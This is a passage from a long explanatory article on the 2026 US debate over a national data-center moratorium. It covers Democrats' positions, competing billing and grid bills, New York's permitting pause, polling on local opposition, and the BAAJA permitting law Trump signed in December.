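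Regulators also have to know which equipment serves data centers. In September, North Carolina regulators refused Duke's request for a gas turbine because of its "staggering" cost and uncertain need. They noted that Duke had signed the White House pledge but had not established to what extent the plant was meant to serve data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Duke denied ‘staggering’ gas ask* (2026).

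### Whose claims about bills hold up?

McGovern said data centers are driving up energy costs, and Pingree said they are straining the grid and "driving up the costs even further". Both are right about PJM, but their claims go beyond the evidence when applied to the whole country. Maine is a poor example of this effect because it is outside PJM and has few large data centers. Its high prices have more to do with New England's dependence on natural gas and the cost of maintaining lines in a stormy, thinly populated state. Pingree did not blame data centers for Maine's current prices, and her worry that they could make things worse there is reasonable.

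EEI's claim that data centers are not raising bills is reasonable for much of the country up to 2024. It is wrong as a national claim in 2026, because EEI's own exception, PJM, serves about a fifth of Americans and includes northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centers. Maloney's more modest statement in May, that data centers can lower rates if the terms are right, is much easier to defend.

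Neither side's case implies that a halt would lower bills soon. A halt would mostly prevent later increases in regions short of power, and it would give up savings like Georgia's in places with spare capacity. Requiring data centers to pay their full cost, and to connect only once new supply is ready for them, would prevent most of the same increases. BAAJA also has a rule on who pays, but a billing rule alone would not end PJM's shortage.

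In November 2025, PJM's market monitor took a position in between, asking federal regulators to confirm that PJM can make large new data centers wait until it can serve them reliably. That could halt many projects in the region for years, but a developer could end its own wait by adding a new power plant, without waiting for Congress to regulate AI.

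## Where do other Democrats stand?

Frank Pallone of New Jersey will probably have more say over the moratorium bill next year than anyone who spoke at the 17 November press conference. He is the ranking member of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the bill, and will likely chair the committee from January. He endorsed a national halt in June, but since July he has described it as a fallback in case Congress fails to regulate data centers. The party's leaders in the House and Senate have not endorsed a halt, and some moderates openly oppose one.

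### Pallone's changing position

In April, Pallone saw "good ideas" in Republican bills on data centers' power demand, Portuondo (2026) reported in *Dems offer cautious backing for GOP data center energy push*. On 24 June he told a subcommittee that the bills before it were a useful first step but "not nearly enough". He then said he favored a national moratorium until Congress finds a way to keep data centers from harming the country's air and water and raising its electricity bills.

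Much of his case was local. Asbury Park, Red Bank, Old Bridge and Sayreville, all in his district, had already sought moratoriums, according to the text of his remarks from the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. He complained of diesel generators, constant noise and approvals without analysis of water use. He also said Mid-Atlantic ratepayers had paid over $9 billion in a year for electricity that data centers need. That figure seems to be the PJM market monitor's estimate for 2025–26, which covers only capacity payments.

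Pallone's condition for lifting a halt covers much less than the moratorium bill's list. It leaves out federal approval of AI products, job losses and the sharing of AI's profits. A halt on his terms could end once Congress passed a strong enough energy and environment law, which is difficult but at least possible.

Within a month, Pallone favored trying regulation first, with a moratorium as a fallback. On 20 July he said that the country "may need a moratorium" if Congress did not set strong enough rules (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, *Pallone Opening Remarks at Full Committee Markup*, 2026). He told Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, published on 29 July, that as chair he would first pursue pollution rules, standards for where companies may build, and protections for ratepayers. If that failed, he said, "the possibility of a moratorium out there is certainly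 real."

Pallone told Siegel that he and Governor Hochul, who had just paused construction in New York, were "kind of both saying the same thing". But it makes a big difference to the companies whether construction stops before Congress negotiates the rules. If it does, every month of delay costs them money, which gives them a reason to accept strict rules. They benefit from delay if they can keep building during the negotiations. They may also doubt that a moratorium would become law, because Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

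A committee chair has other ways to put pressure on companies, such as hearings, subpoenas and refusing to advance bills they want. Over four months, Pallone's staff had already met with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about their energy use and environmental impact. On 28 July he wrote to Musk to demand emissions records and visits to two SpaceXAI sites in the Memphis area, where the company had run gas turbines before seeking air pollution permits. Pallone said SpaceXAI had been the least willing to answer and denied targeting Musk for political reasons.

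In his latest known statement on a halt, on 3 September, he said a federal moratorium "should be put in place" if Congress fails to adopt "strong federal guidelines", according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Republicans for Weak Response to Data Centers Crisis* (2026). This is firmer than "may need", but he did not define strong guidelines or set a deadline for them. In June he had said Americans needed help "now, not in two years", which is hard to reconcile with waiting for a divided government to agree on a law.

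Pallone has made no known statement on a halt since the election. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, still counted him as a supporter in comments to Edwards for a 12 November article. Tarnowski expected someone to propose a moratorium again in the new Congress but thought it "unclear how much steam it will gain".

### What Jeffries and Schumer have said

Hakeem Jeffries of New York, who leads the House Democrats, was Speaker-designate by 30 November, according to *House Democrats scramble to stop another internal revolt* (Solender, 2026). As Speaker, he could keep the moratorium bill off the floor even if Pallone's committee approved it.

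On 30 June, six days after Pallone's endorsement, reporters asked Jeffries about a halt. He said he had not discussed it with Pallone. "That's certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment," he told Politico. Siegel and Portuondo thought he was trying to distance himself from the idea. The words "at this moment" leave him room to change his mind.

In early September, after Trump's "backwards and poor" post, Jeffries said that Americans "want some restraint" so that their electricity and water bills don't keep soaring. He also attacked two House Republicans in competitive districts, David Valadao of California and Mike Lawler of New York, for votes that he said would "unleash data centers on the American people". Restraint could mean anything from a billing rule to a national halt, and his office declined to tell NOTUS which policy he supports. He does not appear to have commented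 on a halt since the press conference.

Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, has been clearer. He told union leaders on 14 July that his caucus wanted data centers to cover their own costs and be good for the places around them, but that "we have not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" Hochul, the governor of the state he represents, signed New York's pause the same day. Schumer may have chosen his words for his audience, since the construction unions want the work. He too seems to have made no public comment on the House Democrats' proposal since 17 November.

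Both leaders have practical reasons to keep quiet. A floor vote on the moratorium bill would divide Democrats and set some unions against others, and the president would almost certainly veto the bill. Members from competitive districts would then have a vote on their record for a bill that didn't become law.

#### Pressure from progressives

Jim McGovern wants a vote on a national halt to get House members on the record. He told NOTUS in September that they should at least get "the opportunity to vote" on one. As the likely chair of the Rules Committee, he would be well placed to press Jeffries for a vote.

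Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch, the group that later hosted the press conference, said Democratic leaders had not come to terms with the energy of the movement against data centers. He predicted "an immediate backlash from their base" if they settled for a weak policy. Adam Hamawy and Will Lawrence, who both joined the press conference, will add two votes for a halt when they take their seats in January.

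Supporters of the moratorium will have trouble forcing the leadership to act. Democrats had won 259 House seats by 6 November, 41 more than the 218 needed for a majority. Only 15 members had sponsored the House bill by the end of August. Jeffries could lose all of them, along with Hamawy and Lawrence, and still pass a bill with only Democratic votes. In a closely divided House, a group that small could have demanded a vote on the moratorium in return for supporting other bills.

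Some progressives may also settle for less than the bill. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who wrote the House version, told NOTUS that voters want something that gives communities real consent over what companies build, "whether that is a moratorium, whether it is a pause". Her bill has no end date, so accepting a pause with one would be a large concession. Becca Balint, a progressive from Vermont, had not taken a position. She said voters were telling Democrats that "we need to take a beat", but that any plan needed careful thought.

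### The moderates' alternative

Kathy Castor of Florida, the top Democrat on the energy subcommittee, disagreed with Pallone as soon as he endorsed a halt. She told Siegel that she understood Pallone's position because towns in his district keep sending him resolutions against data centers. "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now,'" she said. If she becomes the subcommittee's chair, Pallone may have to take a moratorium straight to the full committee.

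Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania has been harsher. Soon after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill in March, he argued that a moratorium would be "China First", according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*. This is also the Trump administration's main strategic objection.

Most of the alternatives these Democrats prefer concern electricity bills. In December 2025, three months before the moratorium bill appeared, Greg Landsman of Ohio introduced the Protecting Families from AI Data Center Energy Costs Act, which would shield households and small businesses from price increases caused by data centers. A supporter of another proposal, the SHIELD Act, said it would make large power users pay their share of grid upgrades and encourage them to run on zero-emission electricity, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation,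 a conservative outlet.

Forty-six House Democrats took a more pro-building position by voting for BAAJA on 1 December, while 165 voted against it, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Permitting 'reform' bill likely to accelerate construction of pipelines* (2026). The 165 cannot all count as supporters of a halt, because the law also eases permits for gas pipelines and export terminals, which many Democrats oppose for reasons unrelated to data centers.

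Some Democrats want more than a billing rule but less than a national halt. Symons writes that Oregon's two senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, tried in November to stop data centers on public land only. That would leave private land open to developers, who have built nearly all their data centers there so far.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act and the GRID Savings Act

The bill that came closest to passing before the election was the Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, which Castor sponsored with the Republican Gabe Evans. E&E News' *Committee sets vote on data center, grid bills* describes it as an attempt to write Trump's pledge with the technology companies into law. But the bill would not have made the companies' promises binding, because it only required states to consider making data centers pay their full costs.

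Congress has used this method since the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978. A state regulator has to hold a hearing on a federal standard and explain its decision in writing, but it may reject the standard. The hearing has some value because consumer advocates can present evidence that the regulator has to answer. But customers might gain nothing if the regulator sides with the utility.

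The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act unanimously in late July. According to the payments and technology news site PYMNTS, the committee also approved two smaller bipartisan bills, one on forecasting power demand and one on making the grid more efficient. Pallone called the energy bills "a good start" that put "some meat on the bones" of Trump's promise. On 3 September he complained that Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise were refusing to bring the Ratepayer Protection Act to the floor because some Republicans had concerns.

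The House passed the bill later that month, and Senate Democrats then blocked it. Edwards recalls that Schumer called it "toothless". Pallone had used the same word in June for the companies' promises under Trump's pledge. The description is fair, since any state can refuse the standard. But House Democrats knew about this weakness when they voted for the bill in committee, and blocking it left the country without even a weak federal standard.

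The election probably influenced the decision. Jon Husted, who led the bill in the Senate, was defending his seat in Ohio, and a new law would have let him and other Republicans tell voters that they had dealt with electricity costs. Democrats could also reasonably have feared that a weak law would reduce the pressure for a stronger one. Their public statements don't show which reason mattered more.

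Tarnowski told Edwards that Democrats had backed stronger proposals instead. One is the GRID Savings Act, which would require data centers that demand at least 150 megawatts to cover the grid costs associated with them. Another is the GRID Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The main proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Which data centers | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium bill | Sites that run AI at scale, and liquid-cooled or high-density sites above 20 megawatts | Stops construction and upgrades until Congress passes further laws |
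| GRID Act | New sites from 20 megawatts; existing sites get ten years | Keeps data centers off the grid |
| GRID Savings Act | Sites from 150 megawatts | Makes them cover the grid costs associated with them |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Large new power customers | Makes states consider a full-cost standard, which they can reject |

A data center that draws 150 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 120,000 average American homes. One half that size can still require expensive new equipment, and under the GRID Savings Act, state rules would still determine who pays for it. A developer might also plan two 140-megawatt sites instead of one 280-megawatt site, unless the law counts connected sites together, as the moratorium bill does.

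The meaning of "grid costs" matters as much as the threshold. If the term covers only new lines and substations, a data center in PJM could pay everything the act requires and still raise capacity prices for everyone else.

Lauren Bridges, who teaches media studies at the University of Virginia, told Edwards she expects Democrats to pursue more than billing rules. She mentioned changes to tax incentives, studies of water use, closer monitoring of emissions and an end to non-disclosure agreements. The moratorium bill includes most of these in some form among its conditions or reporting requirements, so supporters and opponents of a halt could both vote for them.

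### Hochul's pause and other governors' policies

New York's pause is the strictest statewide policy that any Democratic governor has put into effect. Governor Hochul's order of 14 July withholds state environmental permits for new "hyperscale" data centers, those of 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year while officials write rules to protect ratepayers, the grid and the environment. New York had four such data centers in operation and applications for 39 more, according to Green (2026), in *New York Issues US's First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*.

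The order relies on the governor's authority over state agencies, so Hochul can tell officials to withhold permits without asking the legislature. She or a successor can reverse the instruction just as easily. Smaller data centers can go ahead, the four existing sites can keep running, and a large project that already has its state permits can presumably proceed. The moratorium bill would stop that large project even if the building were half finished.

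Developers may also be able to challenge the pause in court by arguing that an executive order cannot suspend the deadlines state law sets for many environmental permit decisions. A statute would be less vulnerable to that challenge. New York's legislature passed a broader moratorium in June, but Hochul still had not signed it on 2 September, when *The Fight Against Data Centers Is Bringing Americans Together* (Kolhatkar, 2026) quoted Thomas Meyer of Food & Water Watch as saying the group was still pushing her to sign. He called the bill "a bit stronger" than the order. Other environmental advocates told Green's publication that the order was a good first step but did not go far enough.

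In April, Maine's Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed what would have been the first statewide moratorium in the country. Representative Chellie Pingree, a Democrat who represents part of Maine, called for a national moratorium in November.

The Democratic governors of Virginia and New Jersey, Abigail Spanberger and Mikie Sherrill, have chosen conditions instead of a pause. Both served in the House as moderates, and both have announced frameworks to hold data centers more accountable. Sherrill calls hers "guardrails" and aims mainly to control costs. Developers that meet the conditions can keep building, whereas large projects in New York have to wait for the state to finish its rules.

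Virginia and New Jersey have different reasons to avoid a halt. Virginia has the country's largest data center industry, and a halt would put many construction jobs there at risk. New Jersey has less to lose, but a pause there would do little for its power bills because it belongs to PJM, and many of the data centers that push up PJM's prices are in other states, especially Virginia. New York has its own grid operator, so limiting demand there should affect the state's prices more directly.

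This regional problem is a good argument for federal action, and Pallone, who represents New Jersey, has more reason than most to make it. But the argument supports a national cost rule as well as a national moratorium, because either would apply in Virginia.

Tim Profeta of Duke University told Edwards that he "would not be surprised" if new Democratic leaders paused data centers while they worked out how to balance community, environmental and economic needs. Judging by Virginia and New Jersey, he expected them to then look for ways to let responsible projects proceed. A short pause is easier for a governor to support than the moratorium bill is for a member of Congress, because the governor's own officials can write the rules and end the pause on time, while the national halt would depend on Congress agreeing about AI.

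### Do voters want a halt or stricter rules?

In a Heatmap poll from the summer, 75 percent of Americans said they would oppose or strongly oppose a data center near where they live. Robinson Meyer, Heatmap's executive editor, said on 23 November that this was a shift of more than 40 points in a year. Kolhatkar puts opposition a year earlier at 42 percent, which makes the rise 33 points. Both figures could be right if Meyer meant the change in net support, the share in favor minus the share against.

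Kolhatkar reports the result as three quarters of Americans opposing data centers in general, then argues for a national moratorium. But the question was narrower, and people can oppose a data center next door and still accept one in an industrial area far away, as they often do with prisons and landfills. The pollsters also didn't ask whether Congress should stop construction.

The November ballot measures don't settle the Democrats' argument either. Edwards writes that voters supported "some form of restriction or ban" in nearly all of them, so both McGovern, who wants a halt, and Schumer, who wants companies to pay their share, can cite the results.

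In an NBC poll from early March, 57 percent of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and only 26 percent felt positive about the technology, the Washington Examiner reports. Some of the opposition to data centers may therefore have little to do with power bills. Allison Clements, a former member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, told Meyer that data centers had become a manifestation of the country's "collective angst over artificial intelligence". If she is right, the cost rules that moderates favor will not end the backlash, and the AI conditions in the moratorium bill address it better than Pallone's shorter list.

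Payments may not end the opposition either. Heatmap's polling found that most Americans would not accept a payment in exchange for a data center in their community. The industry's own poll in Ohio had results more favorable to data centers, but it asked about promises such as low electricity costs, which can seem less like a bribe than a direct payment does.

Clements gave the example of Hayden, Colorado, a town of 2,300 people that is losing its coal plant. Taxes on the plant provide more than half of the schools' funding and at least three quarters of the fire station's budget, so Hayden needs a new source of revenue more than most towns. But when developers came to look at data center sites, the result was a six-month moratorium.

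None of these surveys shows how Democratic voters divide between a halt and stricter rules. A poll would have to offer both options in one question and specify whether the halt has an end date. Many people who like the idea of a one-year pause might not support a halt that lasts until Congress has regulated AI.

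## What did Congress do in the two weeks after the call?

Congress did not vote on the moratorium bill after the 17 November press conference. It passed BAAJA, which makes it easier to build the power lines, pipelines and power plants that data centers depend on. BAAJA also makes data centers pay more for the grid. Trump signed it on 3 December.

BAAJA predates the House Democrats' call. Four senators introduced it on 30 September, seven weeks before the press conference, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). They were the leaders of the Senate's energy and environment committees: Republicans Mike Lee and Shelley Moore Capito, and Democrats Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island. They had negotiated for months. The wider effort to reform permitting goes back to at least 2022,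 when Joe Manchin, then a senator from West Virginia, demanded it in return for supporting a climate and tax law.

### How the bill passed

The Senate approved BAAJA on 19 November by 62 votes to 33. Fifteen Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, voted for it, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The only Republicans to vote against it were Josh Hawley, who had called for a national moratorium the week before, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota.

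Oregon's two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, held up the vote that week by pushing for amendments, including one to ban data centers on public land. Republicans would not guarantee votes on the amendments, and the Senate passed the bill without any from rank-and-file members. Merkley said the sponsors had broken a promise of "a robust amendment process".

The House passed the bill on 1 December by 249 to 176. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to boost data centers*, counted 46 Democrats in favor, so the other 203 were Republicans. About 165 Democrats and 11 Republicans opposed it. Republican leaders wanted to finish during the lame-duck session because supporters would otherwise have had to start again in January, when Democrats would control both chambers.

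### Faster reviews and fewer lawsuits

Much of the law changes the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before they approve or fund it. NEPA has never required agencies to choose the least harmful option, and BAAJA now explicitly states that NEPA does not require a particular outcome.

The changes that matter most for the power supply of data centers are these:

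- **Fewer projects need a review.** The law excludes projects with little federal involvement. The version that the senators introduced would also let agencies rely on an equivalent state or tribal review, and combine two or more "categorical exclusions", which exempt routine kinds of work from detailed study.
- **Agencies have less time.** A 2023 law had already set a two-year limit for the most detailed reviews, with some room for extensions. BAAJA tightens the deadlines.
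- **Opponents have less time to sue.** They must generally challenge an approval within 150 days, MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports. The usual limit for suing a federal agency is six years.
- **Permits are safer once issued.** Blum writes that the law makes it harder for a president's administration to revoke them.

The last change appeals to both parties. In August 2025 the Trump administration ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was about 80 percent complete and had its federal permits. A court later let the work resume. Gas pipeline developers fear the same treatment from a future Democratic president. The protection would also make it harder for such a president to slow data centers by canceling permits for their power supply. Congress could still pass a moratorium, because a new law can override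 an earlier one.

### New power lines

A long-distance power line is harder to approve than a gas pipeline. The federal government can approve the route of an interstate pipeline, but states have traditionally decided the routes of power lines, so one state can block a line that would mostly benefit its neighbors. *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most detailed kind of NEPA review took a median of about 34 months for power lines and 15 months for pipelines, based on 53 power lines and 35 pipelines whose reviews began in 2010 or later.

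BAAJA reduces the power of states to delay certain interstate transmission lines and sets rules for who pays for them. A line between two regions can lower prices in several states, and each state has a reason to hope the others will cover the cost. Josh Harder, a California Democrat, called the cost-sharing rules "by far probably the most important part of this bill" in an interview for *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks* (DiGangi, 2026).

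A high-voltage interstate line takes ten years to build on average, King and colleagues write, so a 34-month federal review accounts for less than a third of the time. The rules on state approval and cost-sharing may therefore save more time than the new deadlines for federal reviews. King and colleagues, who modeled the bill as introduced, expect construction of lines between regions to run at nearly three times the average rate of the last decade or more.

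### Who pays for the grid?

BAAJA requires utilities to charge data centers more for using high-voltage transmission lines and to use the extra money to lower what other customers pay. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimate that data centers would pay $55 billion toward transmission under the bill as introduced, $35 billion more than they might otherwise. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures supported the study.

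This goes further than the Ratepayer Protection Act, which only told states to consider making large customers pay. Heinrich blocked that bill in September, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* (2026). He was negotiating BAAJA at the time, so he had reason to think a stronger rule was achievable.

Transmission is only part of an electricity bill, however. Federal regulators oversee the price of using interstate lines, while states generally set the retail rates that pay for local wires and, in many places, power plants. For those costs, BAAJA has a "Ratepayer Protection Floor", which Goggin and colleagues describe as a set of policies that states "could" adopt. If they are right that it is optional, a household's protection from the cost of a new gas plant depends on its state. But King and colleagues write that the bill explicitly prohibits charging other customers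 for data center costs. After Trump signed the law, Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026), in *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*, still found the details unclear.

King and colleagues project that the provisions they modeled would lower the average household's annual electricity bill in 2040 by $50 to $78, or about $4 to $6.50 a month. This modest saving would come partly from the payment rule and partly from cheaper power reaching the grid. It is relative to what bills would otherwise be in 2040, so bills could still rise from today's level.

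The law does little about the other common complaints. It creates a Data Center Community Assistance Program, which offers local governments technical help in assessing proposed projects. That could help a small county with no engineer on staff when it faces a developer's consultants. But the program does not limit noise, heat or water use, and the law does not make construction depend on Congress regulating AI.

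### Does it override local control or open public land?

Opponents made data centers central to their campaign against the bill. They planned to do so within hours of its release, according to a leaked transcript cited in Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). On 13 October a coalition of 185 groups sent congressional leaders a letter asking them to reject the bill. Food & Water Watch, which hosted the House Democrats' press conference five weeks later, helped publicize the letter. The coalition's announcement, the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026), quotes a policy specialist at the center calling the bill "a golden ticket for huge AI data centers".

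The message could be right even though the groups chose it for tactical reasons. Blum writes that lack of power is the biggest obstacle to new AI data centers, so a law that speeds up power projects helps them even if most of its text is about other things. Some supporters replied that the bill would not help data centers at all. Heatmap rejects that claim, but also denies that the bill was an unqualified gift to the industry.

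Two of the opponents' more specific claims are harder to defend. The first is that the law takes away local control. Liu and colleagues report that the vast majority of data centers are on private land, so developers need approval from state and local authorities. BAAJA does not change zoning, so a county can still refuse to rezone a farm for a data center. The law also does not cancel the local restrictions that voters approved in the midterms, at least 17 of which are outright bans.

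BAAJA does take away some of states' power over the infrastructure that serves a data center. It limits their ability to delay power lines and narrows their ability to challenge projects over water quality. New York used its power over water quality in 2016 to block the Constitution Pipeline, which would have carried gas from Pennsylvania. A state will now find it harder to stop a gas-powered data center by blocking its pipeline, but it can still try to stop the data center directly.

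Brittany Pettersen, a Colorado Democrat, made the second claim. She said the bill "greenlights Trump's agenda" of opening public land to data centers and to more drilling for oil and gas. But Trump had told federal agencies in July 2025 to offer sites to data center developers, and he did not need BAAJA for that. None of the seven titles in the bill as introduced is devoted to data centers. The energy title covers leases and permits for oil, gas, geothermal and other energy projects.

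Pettersen has a point about speed, since a data center on federal land needs federal approval and would benefit from shorter reviews. Merkley and Wyden wanted the bill to keep data centers off public land, but the Senate declined. It is fairer to say Congress left Trump's policy in place and made it easier to carry out.

### One data center under both proposals

BAAJA and the moratorium bill are easier to compare on a single project. Suppose a company wants to build a 300-megawatt AI data center on private farmland. It needs a new high-voltage line that crosses a state border and a stretch of federal land. The two measures do not contradict each other, so Congress could in principle have both on the books:

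| Stage | Under BAAJA | If the moratorium bill also became law |
|---|---|---|
| Local approval of the data center | The county can refuse | Approval cannot start construction during the halt |
| Federal review of the line | Tighter deadlines | The same |
| A state objects to the line | It has less power to delay | The same |
| Opponents sue over the line's federal permit | They generally have 150 days | The same |
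| Paying for the line | The data center pays higher transmission charges | There is no data center to charge |
| Building the data center | It can begin with the necessary approvals | It must wait until Congress passes further laws |

The moratorium bill regulates data centers, not the grid, so the utility could presumably keep building the line. It would have to decide whether to do so without knowing when its main customer would arrive. If it went ahead, other customers might have to pay for the line in the meantime.

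The effect of a halt depends on its length. If the line takes eight years and the building takes two, a halt during the first three years would not delay the data center, because the company would have been waiting for power anyway. If BAAJA succeeds in speeding up the line, a halt would hurt the developer more. A company that builds its own gas plant beside the data center, as many now plan to do, does not have to wait for the line, so a halt would delay it almost immediately.

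So the projects that BAAJA helps most are not always the ones that a halt would hurt first. Opponents of this imaginary data center would still have their best chance at the county's zoning decision under BAAJA, while the moratorium bill could give them a delay even if they never persuaded the county.

### Why Democrats disagreed

Heinrich and Whitehouse wanted to get clean power onto the grid. *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that Whitehouse saw more renewable energy as the goal of the bill. The windiest and sunniest places are often far from cities, so wind and solar farms depend on long power lines more than gas plants do. At the end of 2025, projects with a combined capacity of more than two million megawatts were waiting to connect to the grid, and 85 percent of that capacity was renewable power or storage, according to King and colleagues. Developers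 will never build some of these projects, but the waiting list shows what they would like to build.

Opponents, including the environmental law group Earthjustice and its allies, objected that the same faster reviews would apply to gas plants, pipelines and export terminals, with Trump in charge of the agencies for two more years. Abigail Dillen, the president of Earthjustice Action, the group's political arm, said voters had chosen to check Trump, "not grant him two years of greater power with fewer guardrails". Jen Duggan of the Environmental Integrity Project argued that the added pollution from fossil fuels would outweigh the benefits for renewable energy.

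On greenhouse gases, the modeling supports the bill's sponsors. King and colleagues found that the bill would increase exports of liquefied natural gas by 8 to 15 percent, on top of large increases already under way. American emissions still fell in every case they studied, by 5 million to 148 million metric tons a year in 2040. The low end is negligible, and the high end is somewhat over 2 percent of current American emissions. The result could be less favorable if easier permits lead companies to build more gas-powered data centers, or if customers abroad burn the extra gas instead of using cleaner energy.

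That does not answer most of the other objections. A national fall in carbon emissions does little for someone who lives beside a new gas plant. Tribal nations feared that agencies would approve projects without consulting them properly, and historic preservation groups worried that communities would have less say. The NAACP, the civil rights organization, also opposed the bill.

The sponsors were also counting on agencies under Trump to treat wind and solar projects fairly. The agencies' reviews now have deadlines, but an official who dislikes a wind farm might still meet the deadline and reject it. The day before Trump signed the law, the Environmental Protection Agency released a separate rule that sharply limits how far states can use the Clean Water Act to oversee pipelines, mines and other energy projects. Portuondo expects Trump and the Democrats who helped pass BAAJA to argue over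 where the new investment goes.

#### Should they have waited until January?

Democrats also disagreed about timing. Some thought no better deal was possible with a Republican president, while others did not want to accept the bill's changes to environmental law and to state and tribal authority (DiGangi, 2026, *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist*). Merkley and Wyden wanted to use the party's stronger position in the next Congress to write a law that favored clean energy.

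Waiting would have given Democrats control of the committees and the floor, but Trump would still have had to sign the bill, and with 54 Senate seats the party would have needed Republican votes to end debate. Republicans badly wanted faster permits, though, and by January these would have been one of the few things Democrats could offer them in exchange for stricter rules on data centers. By passing BAAJA in December, Congress used up much of that bargaining power. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether Republicans would have conceded more for faster permits a few months later, which nobody can know.

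### How did the main Democrats vote?

Hakeem Jeffries and Frank Pallone criticized BAAJA on the day the House passed it. Jeffries said some of its changes to NEPA had "gone way too far". Pallone feared it would help the immigration authorities build a detention center in New Jersey and weaken protection for species along the Jersey Shore. Neither remark was about a halt to data centers. The Associated Press story carried by MPR News quotes both men among the critics but doesn't give their votes.

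The main news accounts also do not report how Jim McGovern, Chellie Pingree or the sponsors of the moratorium bill voted. Most of them probably voted no, since nearly four in five voting Democrats did and the group that hosted the press conference campaigned against the bill that came to a vote.

Some opponents accuse Jeffries of having let the bill pass. He could not have kept it off the floor, because Republicans still controlled the House. He could have persuaded Democrats to vote against it, but defeating it would have required 37 of its 46 Democratic supporters to switch, for a vote of 212 to 213. If all 46 had stayed away, it would still have passed by 203 to 176.

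Democratic votes decided the result in the House, but to stop the bill, Jeffries would have had to turn four fifths of its Democratic supporters against it. Many of them presumably agreed with the unions or wanted more clean power. The Associated Press account does not cover how hard he tried to change their minds, and his public criticism does not show that he tried hard, so the accusation remains unproven. It would be easier to make against Schumer, who leads the party in the Senate and voted for the bill.

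These votes don't reliably measure support for a halt. BAAJA covers pipelines, mines, highways and wind farms as well as the power supply of data centers, and most of it was settled before the press conference. A member could vote for it to get cheaper electricity and still want to pause data centers until the new lines were ready. Jeffries criticized the bill but had not endorsed a halt. Hawley, who wants a halt, voted against the bill, but so did Rounds, who is not known to want one.

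The law is better evidence about the narrower question of who should pay. Many Republicans and a minority of Democrats accepted a federal rule that raises costs for data centers, two months after a weaker bill failed in the Senate. Many Democrats who voted no had also campaigned on making the industry pay, but objected to other parts of the package.

### How people received the law

Portuondo reports that Trump signed BAAJA at the Interior Department and promised more infrastructure investment than at any time since the country began building interstate highways. His administration says the law will lead to $1.5 trillion in new energy investment. *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026), which the White House issued after the House vote, presented the law as a victory for workers and families. Heatmap's *13 Thoughts About the Permitting Reform Law* (2026) reports that Manchin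 came to the ceremony but Heinrich and Whitehouse did not. Heatmap's executive editor, Robinson Meyer, sees the law as a break between part of the Democratic Party and the environmental groups that used to count on its support.

Business groups welcomed the law, including the American Clean Power Association, which represents renewable energy companies. Brendan Bechtel, who speaks on regulation for the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, called it "a turning point" in the country's ability to build. He runs the construction company Bechtel, which could win a good deal of the resulting work.

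The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, had endorsed the bill, as had the largest building trades unions. Construction workers stand to gain from faster permits whether they build solar farms, pipelines or data centers. The endorsements made it easier for Democrats to vote against environmental groups, because they could say that unions, another old ally, supported the bill.

The Data Center Coalition did not immediately respond when Liu and colleagues asked for comment. Its members get faster power lines but will have to pay more to use them. On 25 November, Vincent (2026) told industry readers in *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* that the bill could change the economics of data centers and their negotiations with utilities.

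Local opponents said they would carry on. "We still have the power to block many destructive projects," said Mariel Nanasi, whose group is fighting an Oracle data center project in New Mexico. In the first half of 2026, communities had helped block or delay at least 106 data centers, worth about $198 billion in planned investment, according to the monitoring group Data Center Watch. Tony Mendoza, a Sierra Club lawyer involved in a challenge to the gas plants planned for Meta's data center in Louisiana, said the case relies heavily on state law.

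Much now depends on the agencies. Under the bill as introduced, they would have 180 days, until about the start of June 2027, to rewrite their NEPA procedures. McCarthy (2026) writes in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must also decide which of its many new tasks to do first. Heinrich is in line to chair the Senate energy committee from January and could call officials to hearings if they favor gas over the clean power he wanted from the deal.
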